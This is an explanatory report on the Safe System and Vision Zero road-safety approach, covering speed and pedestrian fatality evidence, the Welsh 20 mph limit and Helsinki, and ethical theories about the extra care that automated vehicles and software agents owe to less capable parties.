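# Protecting less capable parties when AI agents share environments with humans

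## What is the Safe System approach, and who counts as less capable?

In the Safe System approach to road safety, planners assume that people will make mistakes, and they design roads, vehicles and speed limits to keep the forces in a crash below the level that would kill or seriously injure someone. Swedish and Dutch road safety experts developed the approach in the 1990s, and governments in much of the world have since adopted some form of it. Automated vehicles, robots and AI systems that buy or negotiate for their users now act among people whom their errors can hurt badly, which raises the question of how much of the approach applies to them.

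Suppose a 1,500 kg car is travelling at 50 km/h down a narrow street, and a 25 kg child is standing at the kerb. A mistake by either the driver or the child could cause a collision, which would be far more dangerous for the child. If the car hits the child and the two move on together, conservation of momentum means that the child goes from rest to about 49 km/h almost at once, while the driver slows by less than 1 km/h, regardless of who made the mistake.

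### From correcting road users to designing for them

Early road safety policy focused mostly on who made the mistake. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments in high-income countries tried to correct human error, relying heavily on driver education, according to the International Transport Forum's *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016). Most countries likewise had a general legal rule that road users must behave so as to avoid accidents. As *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) points out, this meant that whenever an accident happened, at least one road user had by definition broken the rule.

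Obeying the rules would not be enough to prevent serious crashes. The International Transport Forum cites data from some of the pioneering countries in which about 30% of serious crashes came from deliberate violations and risk-taking. Most of the rest came from simple errors of perception or judgement by people who were otherwise following the rules. Helping drivers to err less also has limits. *The Importance of Adopting a Safe System Approach* (2022) reviews treatments meant to keep drivers in their lane or let them recover, such as reflective markers, edge lines that rumble under the tyres, and sealed shoulders. Each cuts injury crashes by 10 to 30%, so 70 to 90% remain. Continuous flexible barriers, which catch the car after the driver has erred, leave about 10 to 15% of severe outcomes. Injury crashes and severe outcomes are slightly different measures, but the gap is too wide for that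 to explain it.

Sweden broke with the older view in 1995, when the infrastructure minister asked Claes Tingvall, the new director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration, what the country's long-term target for road deaths should be. Tingvall answered zero. In *Vision Zero*, a personal history published in 2023, he recalls that the minister liked the answer, but that the head of the administration warned him that evening that a safety director who talked about zero would not last long. In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed a road safety bill based on the idea by a large majority. The policy became known as Vision Zero, and its long-term goal is that nobody dies or is seriously injured in road traffic.

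That aim is limited mainly to deaths and to injuries from which the victim does not recover within a certain period. It largely leaves out dented cars and most bruises. Trafikverket's *This is Vision Zero*, a short statement by the Swedish Transport Administration, identifies the main problem as death and lifelong injury rather than accidents as such. From the same premise, Tingvall and Haworth conclude, against older safety thinking, that a safe junction might have more accidents than a less safe one, as long as none of them can do lasting harm.

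Vision Zero also shifted responsibility for the road system's overall safety to its designers. Road users must follow the rules that the designers set. If they don't, whether from ignorance, unwillingness or inability, or if people get hurt anyway, the designers must take further steps.

Designers also may not trade lives for faster journeys. Road authorities traditionally chose the speed they wanted on a road and then made what safety improvements they could. PIARC's *Safe System*, a chapter from the World Road Association's safety manual, reverses this order. The authority first works out the speed at which a crash on that road will not kill or seriously injure anyone, and then permits that speed. A higher speed requires safer infrastructure, such as a median barrier or a better junction.

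### The four principles

Vision Zero is the ethical goal, and the Safe System approach is the method for reaching it. The method also draws on the Dutch policy of the same period, Sustainable Safety. The International Transport Forum boils it down to four principles:

1. People make mistakes that can lead to crashes.
2. The human body can tolerate only a limited amount of force before harm occurs.
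3. Those who design, build, manage and use roads and vehicles share the responsibility for preventing serious harm, together with those who provide care after a crash.
4. Planners must strengthen every part of the system, so that if one part fails the others still protect people.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *What Is a Safe System Approach?* lists six principles, because it states separately that death and serious injury are unacceptable and that agencies should look for hazards before anyone crashes.

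The fourth principle draws heavily on the work of the psychologist James Reason, who pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The National Academies' *Applying the Safe System Approach to Transportation Planning, Design, and Operations* (2025) gives the example of a wire-rope barrier at the road's edge that catches the car when its lane-keeping technology fails. If two layers each fail one time in ten, both will fail one time in a hundred, but only if they fail independently. A lane-keeping camera and a tired driver provide less protection than two independent layers because low sun can impair both at once.

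How much misbehaviour the system should forgive is less settled. The National Academies extend protection even to people who travel recklessly. Tingvall and Haworth were more cautious in 1999. They assumed that everyone wears a seat belt when setting safe speeds, and thought it might be unrealistic to build a safe road for people who do not. Both positions include protection for a child who runs after a ball.

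Some still hold the older view. When the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration in July 2026 committing states to the Safe System approach, 162 countries voted for it and one, the United States, voted against, according to Cullinan's *World Commits to Cut Traffic Deaths* (2026). The American delegate objected mainly to the declaration's climate and environmental content, but also described road safety as a matter of engineering, sober driving and "personal responsibility". WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) reports that 1.16 million people died in road crashes in 2025, and that more than half of all people killed on the roads were not in a car.

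### Why speed is the main lever

What injures people in a crash is energy. A moving object of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy

E = ½mv²

and the square is what matters for policy. The 1,500 kg car has about 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h and about 52 at 30 km/h. A 40% cut in speed has removed 64% of the energy, where a 40% cut in mass would have removed only 40%.

For the child at the kerb, speed matters even more relative to mass than the formula alone implies, because the car is so much heavier than the child that its exact mass hardly matters. In the same simple collision, halving the car's mass to 750 kg would still leave the child moving at 48 km/h instead of 49, while slowing the full-weight car to 30 km/h would keep the child's speed just under 30. The shape and stiffness of the car's front also matter, but this calculation leaves them out. Mass matters more when two vehicles collide,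 which is why, as PIARC notes, Dutch planners try to limit differences in mass, size and direction as well as in speed.

Tingvall and Haworth derived maximum speeds for a well-designed car from this reasoning. The limit is 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h at junctions where one car can hit another side-on, 70 km/h on roads where cars can collide head-on, and 100 km/h or more where none of these collisions is possible. Each limit depends on who or what the car might hit and how much impact that person or vehicle can withstand. Researchers have since fitted curves to crash records and found that the risk of injury rises steeply with impact speed.

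### Three ways of being less capable

Traffic planners use the term *vulnerable road users* for people without a protective shell, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and wheelchair users. Official definitions have differed on what makes them vulnerable. The one in EU law, which the European Commission quotes, starts with "non-motorised road users" and adds motorcyclists and people with disabilities or reduced mobility and orientation. The British standards body BSI used similar wording in its vocabulary for automated vehicles until 2022. BSI's *vulnerable road user* (2023) stopped using motorisation as a criterion and defined the group as people with less crash protection than those inside a vehicle's bodywork.

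Road users can be vulnerable in two ways. The Australian Automobile Association's *Vulnerable road users* separates lacking a shield that absorbs energy from having a body that injures more easily, and adds that some people have both problems. A fit motorcyclist has only the first problem, while a frail passenger in a large car has only the second.

Both are ways of being less able to absorb harm. A party can also be less able to avoid it, or less able to notice it afterwards and obtain redress. Road safety writers say little about redress, probably because a victim seldom fails to notice a car crash, and police and insurers exist to deal with one. It matters much more in online dealings, where someone can lose money and never find out. A *less capable party*, then, is a person or agent less able than others present to avoid harm, to absorb it, or to notice it and obtain redress. It is easy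 to imagine all three weaknesses beside a robot or in an online deal as well as on the road:

| | On the road | Beside a robot | In an online deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able to avoid harm | A six-year-old who misjudges how fast a car is coming | A visitor to a warehouse who cannot guess which way the arm will swing | A first-time seller who cannot tell a low offer from a fair one |
| Less able to absorb it | An 80-year-old whose hip breaks in a fall that would bruise someone younger | A patient with brittle bones whom a care robot lifts | A tenant who cannot pay the rent after losing a deposit |
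| Less able to notice it and obtain redress | A pedestrian with dementia who cannot describe the car afterwards | A temporary cleaner whom a robot knocks, with nobody to report it to | A shopper who never learns that others paid less for the same thing |

Because the definition compares a party with "others present", a cyclist is the less capable party next to a lorry but the more capable one next to a toddler on a shared path. A party can also have one weakness without another. A wealthy buyer may have no idea what a second-hand boat is worth but be able to absorb the loss if they overpay. A market trader on a low income may be good at spotting tricks but be ruined by one that works.

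### Two kinds of margin

*Margin* is room left for error, beyond what is needed when everything goes as expected. A car that passes 30 cm from the child does no harm if nothing unexpected happens. The extra metre a careful driver leaves and the lower speed are both margin.

Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity, and a safety margin can lower either factor. *Safe System*, a guide from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), sorts road measures by which factor they lower. Separating people from cars in space, with a pavement or a cycle track, makes errors less likely to cause collisions. So does separating them in time, as when a traffic signal stops all cars and gives pedestrians the whole junction. Lower speeds, softer vehicle fronts and shallower impact angles make the collisions that still happen less severe.

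Roundabouts can reduce deaths far more than they reduce crashes. Tingvall describes coming across a 1995 presentation that compared them with conventional junctions. According to the comparison, roundabouts had cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90% but had done little or nothing to reduce crashes with only minor injuries. Drivers still made mistakes and hit each other, but at speeds and angles from which a modern car could protect them. Counting crashes would therefore have missed most of the benefit. The result applies to people inside cars and is not direct evidence about the child.

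Lowering speed is unusual because it increases both kinds of margin at once. Suppose a child steps out 13 metres ahead of a car whose driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h, the car stops just before reaching the child. At 50 km/h, it travels almost 14 metres before the driver starts to brake, so it hits the child at full speed.

An AI system that buys things for its user (a *software agent*) could also have both kinds of margin. Asking the user to confirm a purchase makes a bad one less likely, and a spending cap or a right to cancel limits the loss from one. A margin against the chance of harm usually requires someone to have foreseen the error, but a spending cap works even when nobody has. Neither kind of margin does much for a person who cannot tell that something went wrong, so that person needs somebody else to keep a record and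 check it.

### Where the analogy may fail

Applying the Safe System approach to AI agents in general is an analogy that still needs testing. The approach applies quite directly to automated vehicles, which drive without a human driver in at least some areas or conditions, because a child's body tolerates the same force whether a person or software is driving. It applies a little less directly to robots that touch people. For software agents, the analogy may fail in at least three ways.

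One difficulty in applying the Safe System approach to AI agents is that there is no measured tolerance curve for being overcharged, misled or outbargained. Tingvall and Haworth treat injury as a dose-response relationship, with mechanical force as the dose and a threshold below which serious injury does not occur. All of the approach's speed limits are based on that threshold. Financial harm is harder to measure this way because a loss of 200 euros can be a nuisance to one household and make another miss a rent payment, and the same household may be in a different position next month. Keeping harm below what a person can take is a good intention, but without a threshold engineers have no number to design to.

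Environments shared with AI agents also have no single designer. Roads do not really have one either. The International Transport Forum counts road managers, carmakers, police, health services, schools and politicians among the system's designers, but concedes that their responsibility is more an ethical statement than a legal duty. *Nollvisionen*, a Swedish study, traces the effort between 1997 and 2009 to make it a formal legal responsibility, and Tingvall was still suggesting in 2023 that a "duty of care" law might be needed. But a road authority can at least rebuild a junction where people keep dying. When two software agents make a deal on a third company's website, the developers of both models, the firms that deployed them, the users who instructed them and the site's owner all shape what happens, so it is hard to say which of them has to act after a failure.

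The analogy is probably weakest on the agent's duty to its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. A passenger whose car slows down for a child loses a few seconds. When an agent negotiates the purchase of a used car, the buyer loses every euro it leaves to an inexperienced seller, and may have chosen the agent because it drives a hard bargain. Vision Zero settles the equivalent conflict on the road with the rule that nobody may trade life and health for other benefits. Most deals put nobody's life at stake, so that rule does not settle this conflict, and deciding what the stronger side owes requires a moral argument that road engineers never needed to make.

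## What does road safety evidence show about protecting people outside cars?

A pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slow impact than a fast one. In Wales and several European cities, fewer people were hurt after governments lowered speed limits. It is harder to say how much of the decline came from lower speeds, because casualties also change with the weather, traffic and how police record injuries.

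### Who dies on the road

Road crashes killed 19,350 people in the EU in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026). In Finland, far more of the dead were in cars than on foot. Of the 180 people killed there in 2025, 96 were in passenger cars, 25 were pedestrians and 20 were cyclists (Statistics Finland, *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December*). In the first seven months of 2026, 58 people in passenger cars and 13 pedestrians were killed (Statistics Finland, *Road traffic accidents claimed 18 lives in July 2026*, 2026).

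These counts depend heavily on exposure, which is how much time or distance each group spends in traffic. In Welsh Government statistics for 2025, about 2 car and taxi occupants died for every billion kilometres their vehicles travelled, compared with 11 cyclists and 160 motorcyclists. The cyclist figure rests on only about two deaths, but serious injury rates show a similar gap, at 468 for cyclists and 22 for car and taxi occupants. Traffic counts do not cover walking, so pedestrians have no comparable rate. However, 36% of the 452 pedestrian casualties in Wales were killed or seriously injured, compared with about 22% of casualties in cars, taxis and minibuses.

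### How the risk of death rises with speed

Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, pooled 20 studies of frontal impacts with pedestrians. Fifteen of the studies, with 36,138 pedestrians between them, covered deaths. Each extra km/h of impact speed raised the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by about 11%. Their results correspond roughly to the curve

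p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.102(v − 59)))

where v is the impact speed in km/h and p is the probability of death. That probability is 5% at 30 km/h, 10% at 37, 13% at 40, 29% at 50, 50% at 59 and 90% at 80. Going from 30 to 50 km/h therefore makes death almost six times as likely.

The absolute levels of these risks are less certain. Severe crashes are more likely than mild ones to enter a research database, and many early studies did not correct for that. They put the risk of death at 60 km/h at 80 to 90%, whereas a 2011 review that Hussain and colleagues cite put it at about 20%. Only five of the 20 pooled studies weighted their data to match national death rates. When Hussain and colleagues used only weighted studies, the odds of death still rose by 9% per km/h. But this checks only how steeply the risk rises. Oversampling deaths mainly raises the whole curve without changing its slope, so the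 5% estimate at 30 km/h could still be too high.

Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so the published studies may not be a fair sample of all the research. Newer studies tended to find a slightly weaker effect of speed, possibly because car fronts have become softer and emergency care has improved. One Japanese study supplied about 90% of the pedestrians, but leaving it out did not change the estimate.

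Two American studies, both using weighted data, can be compared. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Tefft, 2013) used crashes from 1994 to 1998. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) used 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022. The later study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

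| Risk of death | Pooled studies from six countries | US crashes, 1994–1998 | US crashes, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 km/h | 39 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 50% | 59 km/h | 65 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 90% | 80 km/h | 88 km/h | 86 km/h |

Nobody disputes that the risk of death climbs steeply with speed, but the estimates differ most at the speeds that matter most in towns. A recent German analysis that Monfort and Mueller cite is even further from the pooled curve, with a 10% risk at 56 km/h. Quoting a single death risk for 50 km/h means choosing between figures that differ by a factor of about three.

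Even if the risk of death at 30 km/h were lower, pedestrians could still be seriously injured at that speed. Safe System researchers commonly treat a speed as safe if it carries at most a 10% risk of serious injury, and Monfort and Mueller found that pedestrians reach that risk at 24 km/h. Their formula gives a risk of about 16% at 30 km/h. *Utilising Human Crash Tolerance to Design an Interim and Ultimate Safe System*, an Australian planning study, allows 30 km/h at pedestrian crossings on some busy streets as an interim measure, but its eventual design lowers that to 10 km/h.

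### Age and the shape of the car

All these curves describe an average pedestrian, but older people are much more vulnerable. Tefft found that a 70-year-old faces about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit at a speed 11.8 mph (19 km/h) higher. A limit of 30 km/h therefore protects the 70-year-old about as well as a limit of 49 km/h would protect the 30-year-old. The IIHS data show a smaller effect of age on the risk of serious injury. By the study's formula, being 40 years older raises that risk as much as about 13 km/h of extra speed.

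The height of a vehicle's front also affects how badly a pedestrian is hurt. In the crashes Monfort and Mueller studied, the front edge of the bonnet was 75 cm high on the median car and 109 cm high on the median pickup truck. With speed and the pedestrian's age and sex held at their averages, the risk of serious injury was 29% for the car and 60% for the pickup. A high front hits the torso instead of the legs, and tends to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path instead of up onto the bonnet.

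Vehicle height also matters more at higher speeds. At 24 km/h, the risk of serious injury was 9% with the car and 11% with the pickup. At 56 km/h, it was 52% with the car and 91% with the pickup. Slowing down therefore removes most of the added risk from a taller vehicle.

However, the sample contained only 18 pickups, and the difference in deaths (2.7% against 12%) could be due to chance. Monfort and Mueller also excluded everyone under 16, because the effect depends on the vehicle's height relative to the person's. Even an ordinary car's bonnet probably strikes a 25 kg child above the centre of gravity, so the adult figures may well understate the danger to children.

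### How far a car travels before it stops

Impact speed depends on how much braking the driver manages before the collision. A car at speed v, whose driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

to stop. With one second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car at 30 km/h covers 8.3 m before the brakes come on and another 5.0 m while slowing, so it stops in about 13.3 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m in the reaction time alone and needs 27.7 m in all.

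If a child steps out 13.3 m ahead, the slower car again stops just in time, while the faster one hits the child at full speed. On the pooled curve, the risk of death from that impact is 29%. A car travelling at 40 km/h would hit the child at about 35 km/h, with a risk of about 8%.

If the child steps out only 5 m ahead, neither driver can brake in time, but the child's risk of death is 5% if hit by the 30 km/h car, compared with 29% for the faster car.

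### The 20 mph limit in Wales

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit from 30 to 20 mph (48 to 32 km/h) on restricted roads, which are mostly residential or busy pedestrian streets with streetlights. The length of road with a 20 mph limit grew from 870 km to about 13,000 km. Because most 30 mph roads became 20 mph roads that day, analysts count collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads together.

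*What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), by the Welsh Parliament's research service, Senedd Research, compares Wales with England and Scotland, where local authorities decide on 20 mph limits street by street. The figures below compare the year to the second quarter of 2023, before the change, with the year to the end of 2024.

| Change | Wales | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
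| Collisions, 20 and 30 mph roads | −22.5% | −4.7% | +1.5% |
| Collisions, other roads | −0.2% | −1.3% | −7.4% |
| Casualties, 20 and 30 mph roads | −23.8% | −5.2% | +3.1% |
| Killed or seriously injured, 20 and 30 mph roads | −11.0% | +0.3% | +8.0% |

If collisions on these Welsh roads had followed the English trend, there would have been about 23% more than there were. This comparison is better than a before-and-after count because it allows for anything that affected both countries, such as newer cars.

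Regression to the mean is also less of a worry here than in many road safety evaluations. It arises when an authority makes changes to a street after an unusually bad year, because casualties would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Wales changed the speed limit on most of its 30 mph roads at once, regardless of their recent casualty record.

Missing traffic data leave a bigger gap in the evidence. OSR (2026), the UK's statistics regulator, notes that there are no official data on how much traffic uses roads with each speed limit, and advises scepticism towards very confident claims that the limit caused the fall. If drivers moved to faster roads, some of the risk may have moved with them. Casualties on other Welsh roads rose by 4.4%, although collisions there did not rise. A general decline in driving cannot explain the fall, since total traffic in Wales was 2% higher in 2025 than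 in 2022. The Welsh Government (2026) has left an independent evaluator to judge whether the available traffic data are good enough to use. The second stage of the evaluation was due to begin in October 2026.

The most recent figures look better still. Police recorded 299 collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads in Wales between April and June 2026, 37% fewer than the 477 in the same quarter of 2023, according to Browning's *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (2026). However, the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* shows that collisions on these roads fell by 22% between spring 2025 and spring 2026 alone, long after the limit had changed, and by 19% on all Welsh roads. Something besides the introduction of the limit must have contributed. Figures for the whole of 2025 are probably a steadier guide. Collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads that year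 were 22% below 2022 and 2% above 2024.

Many drivers in Wales exceed the 20 mph limit. The European Transport Safety Council's *Wales' first full year of 20 mph default limits* (2025) reports that only 54% of vehicles at the monitoring sites were travelling at 24 mph or less in winter 2024/25. Those sites are on main through roads, according to Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data*, so they may not represent quiet residential streets. *Wales 20mph* (2025), a briefing by 20's Plenty, which campaigns for the lower limit, reports that average speed fell by 2.4 mph, about a quarter of the reduction in the limit. If impact speeds fell by the same amount, the pooled curve implies that a pedestrian's odds of dying in a collision would drop by about a third.

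Peters (2026), in *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*, reports that the party Reform Wales wants to abolish the 20 mph limit after 1,361 people died or were seriously injured in 2025. That total covers every road in Wales, including those where the limit did not change. Two of the four Welsh police forces now classify injuries from a fixed list instead of relying on an officer's judgement, and forces that do so record more injuries as serious. Figures that adjust for this still show a 9% rise across Wales between 2024 and 2025, compared with 4% for Great Britain, so recording does not explain the whole increase. On the 20 and 30 mph roads, deaths and serious injuries fell by 11% up to the end of 2024, or by 17% after the same kind of adjustment.

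People in cars also gained a good deal from a policy that many would associate with pedestrians. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports about 400 fewer casualties among drivers and passengers on 20 and 30 mph roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23. Before the change, there were roughly 2,300 casualties a year among all road users. A large fall among car occupants is unsurprising because they make up most casualties, but it does mean that the extra margin of safety for pedestrians did not simply come at drivers' expense.

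### Helsinki and other cities

Monfort and Mueller cite a 2024 review by Yannis and Michelaraki of 40 European cities, where crashes, injuries and deaths all fell after the cities adopted city-wide 30 km/h limits. Cities often improve crossings and install cameras at around the same time, so those measures may have contributed to the declines. Boston provides more direct evidence on speed. After it lowered its default limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2017, speeding above 25 mph fell by only 3%, but speeding above 35 mph fell by 29%. A lower limit can therefore have little effect on overall speeding but a large effect on the fastest drivers, who are the most likely to kill someone.

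Helsinki, a city of almost 690,000 people, had no road deaths for a year starting in July 2024. Heinz (2025), in *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning*, reports that more than half of the city's streets have a 30 km/h limit. The city has also built 60 fixed speed-camera points, mostly on roads with limits of 40 km/h or more, and uses crash and speed data to find dangerous stretches of road. Roni Utriainen, a traffic engineer for the city, said lower limits were a key measure but not sufficient alone.

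A year with no road deaths is weaker evidence than it sounds. Helsinki had four road deaths in 2024 before its year without deaths began. If its true average were four a year, the chance of no deaths in any given 12 months would be about 2%. With an average of two, it would be about 14%. Some European cities will have such a year by chance, and those are the ones journalists write about. Euronews' *Zero deaths* (2026) was still presenting Helsinki as a world reference a year later.

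Helsinki's long-term fall in traffic injuries is harder to attribute to chance. *This City Just Went a Whole Year Without a Traffic Death* (Silvestro, 2025) reports 277 injuries in the year without a death, compared with nearly 1,000 a year in the 1980s. But cars and medicine also improved over those four decades, and there is no comparison city to show what would have happened without Helsinki's policies.

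### Cycle tracks and emergency braking

A separated cycle track has a kerb, barrier or median between cyclists and cars, whereas an ordinary cycle lane usually has only paint. The track should prevent most collisions with overtaking cars, even when a driver is distracted or speeding. It protects cyclists much less where they have to cross paths with cars, and in Wales 66% of cyclist casualties in 2025 occurred at junctions. A track that ends shortly before each junction could therefore fail to prevent most cyclist casualties.

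Cycle tracks are difficult to evaluate because they change who cycles and where. If a new track attracts twice as many cyclists and casualties stay the same, each cyclist's risk has halved, but the casualty count shows no benefit. Authorities may also build tracks where several cyclists have recently been hurt, and casualties there could then fall through regression to the mean alone. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Helsinki* describes big improvements to the city's walking and cycling infrastructure, but they came alongside the lower speed limits and extra cameras, so Helsinki's experience does not settle how much tracks contribute.

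Automatic emergency braking is easier to study, since otherwise similar cars come with and without it. The system uses cameras or other sensors to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver has not reacted. A 2022 study by Cicchino, cited by Monfort and Mueller, found that vehicles with a version that detects pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than vehicles without it, and a 30% lower rate of pedestrian injuries. Among Subarus on which the system was optional, insurance claims for pedestrian injuries were 35% lower for cars that had it. Buyers who pay for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, so some of that difference may come from the drivers.

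In the braking example, a system that began to brake the instant the child stepped out 13.3 m ahead would cut the car's impact speed from 50 km/h to about 9 km/h. A theoretical assessment found that high-performing systems could prevent 84 to 87% of pedestrian deaths, a much larger effect than anyone has measured in traffic. The gap may exist partly because real systems need time to detect a person and miss some people more often than others. Cicchino found no benefit on roads with limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. At 80 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 35 m to stop even with no reaction time, so emergency braking is a poor substitute for a lower limit.

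### Fewer collisions or milder ones?

Some measures work almost entirely by preventing collisions, or almost entirely by making them milder. A barrier prevents collisions by keeping cyclists and cars apart. A lower bonnet makes impacts milder, though it might also prevent some by giving the driver a better view. The crash figures for emergency braking suggest that it mostly helps by preventing collisions. Crashes fell by 27% and injuries by 30%, whereas injuries should have fallen by much more than crashes if the braking had mainly made collisions milder. However, injury counts don't show whether some injuries became less severe.

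Lower speed prevents some collisions and makes the rest less deadly. In the braking example, the 50 km/h car needs 27.7 m to stop. If children step out at random distances up to that point, the car hits all of them, and about 20% die on the pooled curve. The 30 km/h car hits only about half, and about 4% of those die. Deaths fall by roughly 90%, more because impacts are milder than because some are avoided. This calculation assumes that every driver reacts in one second and that traffic actually slows by 20 km/h, about five times the reduction in average speed in Wales.

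In the Welsh figures, by contrast, deaths and serious injuries fell by less than casualties as a whole (17% against 24%), even after the adjustment for police recording. This seems to suggest that milder impacts did not produce most of the gain, but the police data include only collisions in which somebody was hurt. When a lower speed turns a slight injury into no injury, the collision drops out of the data, which also lowers the casualty total.

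Insurance claims can help here because they also cover crashes that damage only the vehicles. The 20's Plenty briefing says that the insurer Esure received 20% fewer vehicle damage claims in Wales than it expected. This is one company's figure, reported by a campaign group, and slower crashes may do too little damage to be worth a claim. Still, it suggests that a good part of the Welsh gain came from fewer collisions.

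## Do stronger parties owe weaker ones extra care?

Under most moral theories, a driver should slow down near a child, because a few lost seconds matter much less than the child's life. The theories differ more when protecting one group puts another at greater risk, for example when a car gives a cyclist more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic.

### What different moral theories recommend

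Suppose a city has to choose one of four settings for its automated cars. In this invented example, cyclists spend 1 million hours a year on the road, and people in cars spend 10 million. With human drivers, 20 people in each group suffer serious injuries every year, so an hour of cycling is ten times as dangerous as an hour in a car.

| Setting | Cyclists injured | Car occupants injured | Total |
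|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers (no automation) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Little room for cyclists | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Same room for everyone | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Extra room for cyclists | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Maximum room for cyclists | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Utilitarians judge a choice by its total effect on everyone's wellbeing. In most real traffic, they would take extra care around people without a protective shell, because the same caution prevents more harm there. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h, for example, makes a collision much less deadly for a pedestrian but changes little for the people in the car. The weakness of this argument is that extra care for vulnerable people can sometimes increase total harm. If giving cyclists little room caused the fewest injuries overall, and all the injuries were equally bad, utilitarians would give cyclists little room.

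Another answer is to treat everyone identically, with the same speed and passing distance whoever is there. This rule is easy to check and doesn't require sorting people into groups. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this idea of equality in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He argued that if one child is dying of a disease that merely makes another uncomfortable, a parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine is not showing them equal concern. Similarly, a car that leaves a one-metre gap when passing either a lorry or a cyclist protects the cyclist much less.

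John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would accept inequalities in wealth and power only if these benefited the least advantaged. This reasoning resembles the maximin principle, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome for anyone is least bad. Applied to the risk of injury per hour, maximin favours giving cyclists as much room as possible. However, Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, which differ greatly from traffic software. The economist John Harsanyi also objected that people who did not know their place would sensibly choose the best average outcome instead. Under maximin, hundreds of extra injuries in cars would be acceptable to prevent one cyclist's injury, as long as an hour in a car remained safer than an hour on a bicycle.

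Derek Parfit's *priority view* is less extreme. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that large benefits to better-off people can still outweigh it. If preventing a cyclist's injury counts twice as much as preventing a car occupant's, the best setting is extra room for cyclists, while if it counts four times as much, maximum room is slightly better. The view does not include a specific weight. Parfit was also concerned with how well people's lives go overall, so a wealthy cyclist is probably not worse off in his sense than a cleaner on the bus, despite being at more risk.

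In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that people have special duties to their children, patients or clients because those people are especially vulnerable to their actions, rather than because they took the duties on, as is usually thought. Strangers can be equally vulnerable, so the argument applies to a child at the kerb and to an inexperienced seller facing a buyer's software agent. But the buyer also depends on the agent, and may be no better able than the seller to check its work. Goodin's principle therefore gives both of them a claim on the agent, but doesn't settle how to divide the money.

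The other theory puts the duty on whoever creates the danger. George Fletcher, a legal scholar, argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people should pay for harm they cause, even if they weren't at fault, when they impose a much greater risk on the victim than the victim imposes on them. Two similar cars endanger each other about equally, but a car endangers a pedestrian far more than the pedestrian endangers the car, as the collision with the 25 kg child showed. This is the idea behind *strict liability*, under which an injured person can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

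Nearly all these theories support the extra margin when it takes only time, and only the demand for identical treatment conflicts with it. The choice of theory matters when the margin moves risk from one person to another.

### The European expert group's recommendations

Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) addressed that problem for the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The 14 experts made 20 recommendations, two of which deal directly with how automated vehicles should distribute risk.

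Recommendation 1 is that automated vehicles should not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving, either overall or for any category of road user. In the invented city, this rules out giving cyclists little room, which would injure 22 of them instead of 20, and giving them maximum room, which would raise injuries in cars from 20 to 24. Less congestion or pollution cannot make up for an increase in harm. The requirement applies to each new model and software update, so a company cannot use the good record of the rest of its fleet to offset a dangerous version.

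Applying the test to every update will be difficult. Serious crashes are rare, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that conclusive injury statistics could take decades to collect. A fair comparison with human drivers also has to match the automated vehicles' roads, weather and safety equipment. The researchers therefore want companies to track injuries, near-collisions and the performance of individual functions, such as recognising traffic lights.

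Recommendation 5 goes further and allows automated vehicles to behave differently around vulnerable road users in order to reduce existing inequalities in risk. If cyclists suffer a larger share of deaths than their share of time on the road, and cars are involved in many of those deaths, regulators could require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce the disparity. The vehicles might slow down near cyclists or give them more space, even if that leaves less space for others. Bonnefon and colleagues attach three conditions:

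- The vehicle must be able to detect these road users and respond to them accurately and reliably.
- There must be evidence that the group suffers a lot of harm relative to its exposure.
- Protecting the group must not raise the total harm to any other group above its current baseline.

The second condition depends on how researchers measure exposure. In the Welsh figures, cyclists suffered about 21 times as many serious injuries per kilometre as people in cars. If cyclists average 15 km/h and cars 40 km/h, the ratio per hour is only about 8. Either ratio would justify extra care, but there is no such rate for Welsh pedestrians. If the condition is applied strictly, pedestrians could be denied extra room because nobody has measured how much they walk.

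The third condition is weaker than it may look. Giving cyclists extra room, rather than giving everyone the same room, prevents six injuries to cyclists but causes eight more in cars. This still meets the condition, because the 18 injuries in cars are fewer than the 20 under human drivers. Even if automated vehicles make everyone safer than before, there can still be a choice about who benefits most.

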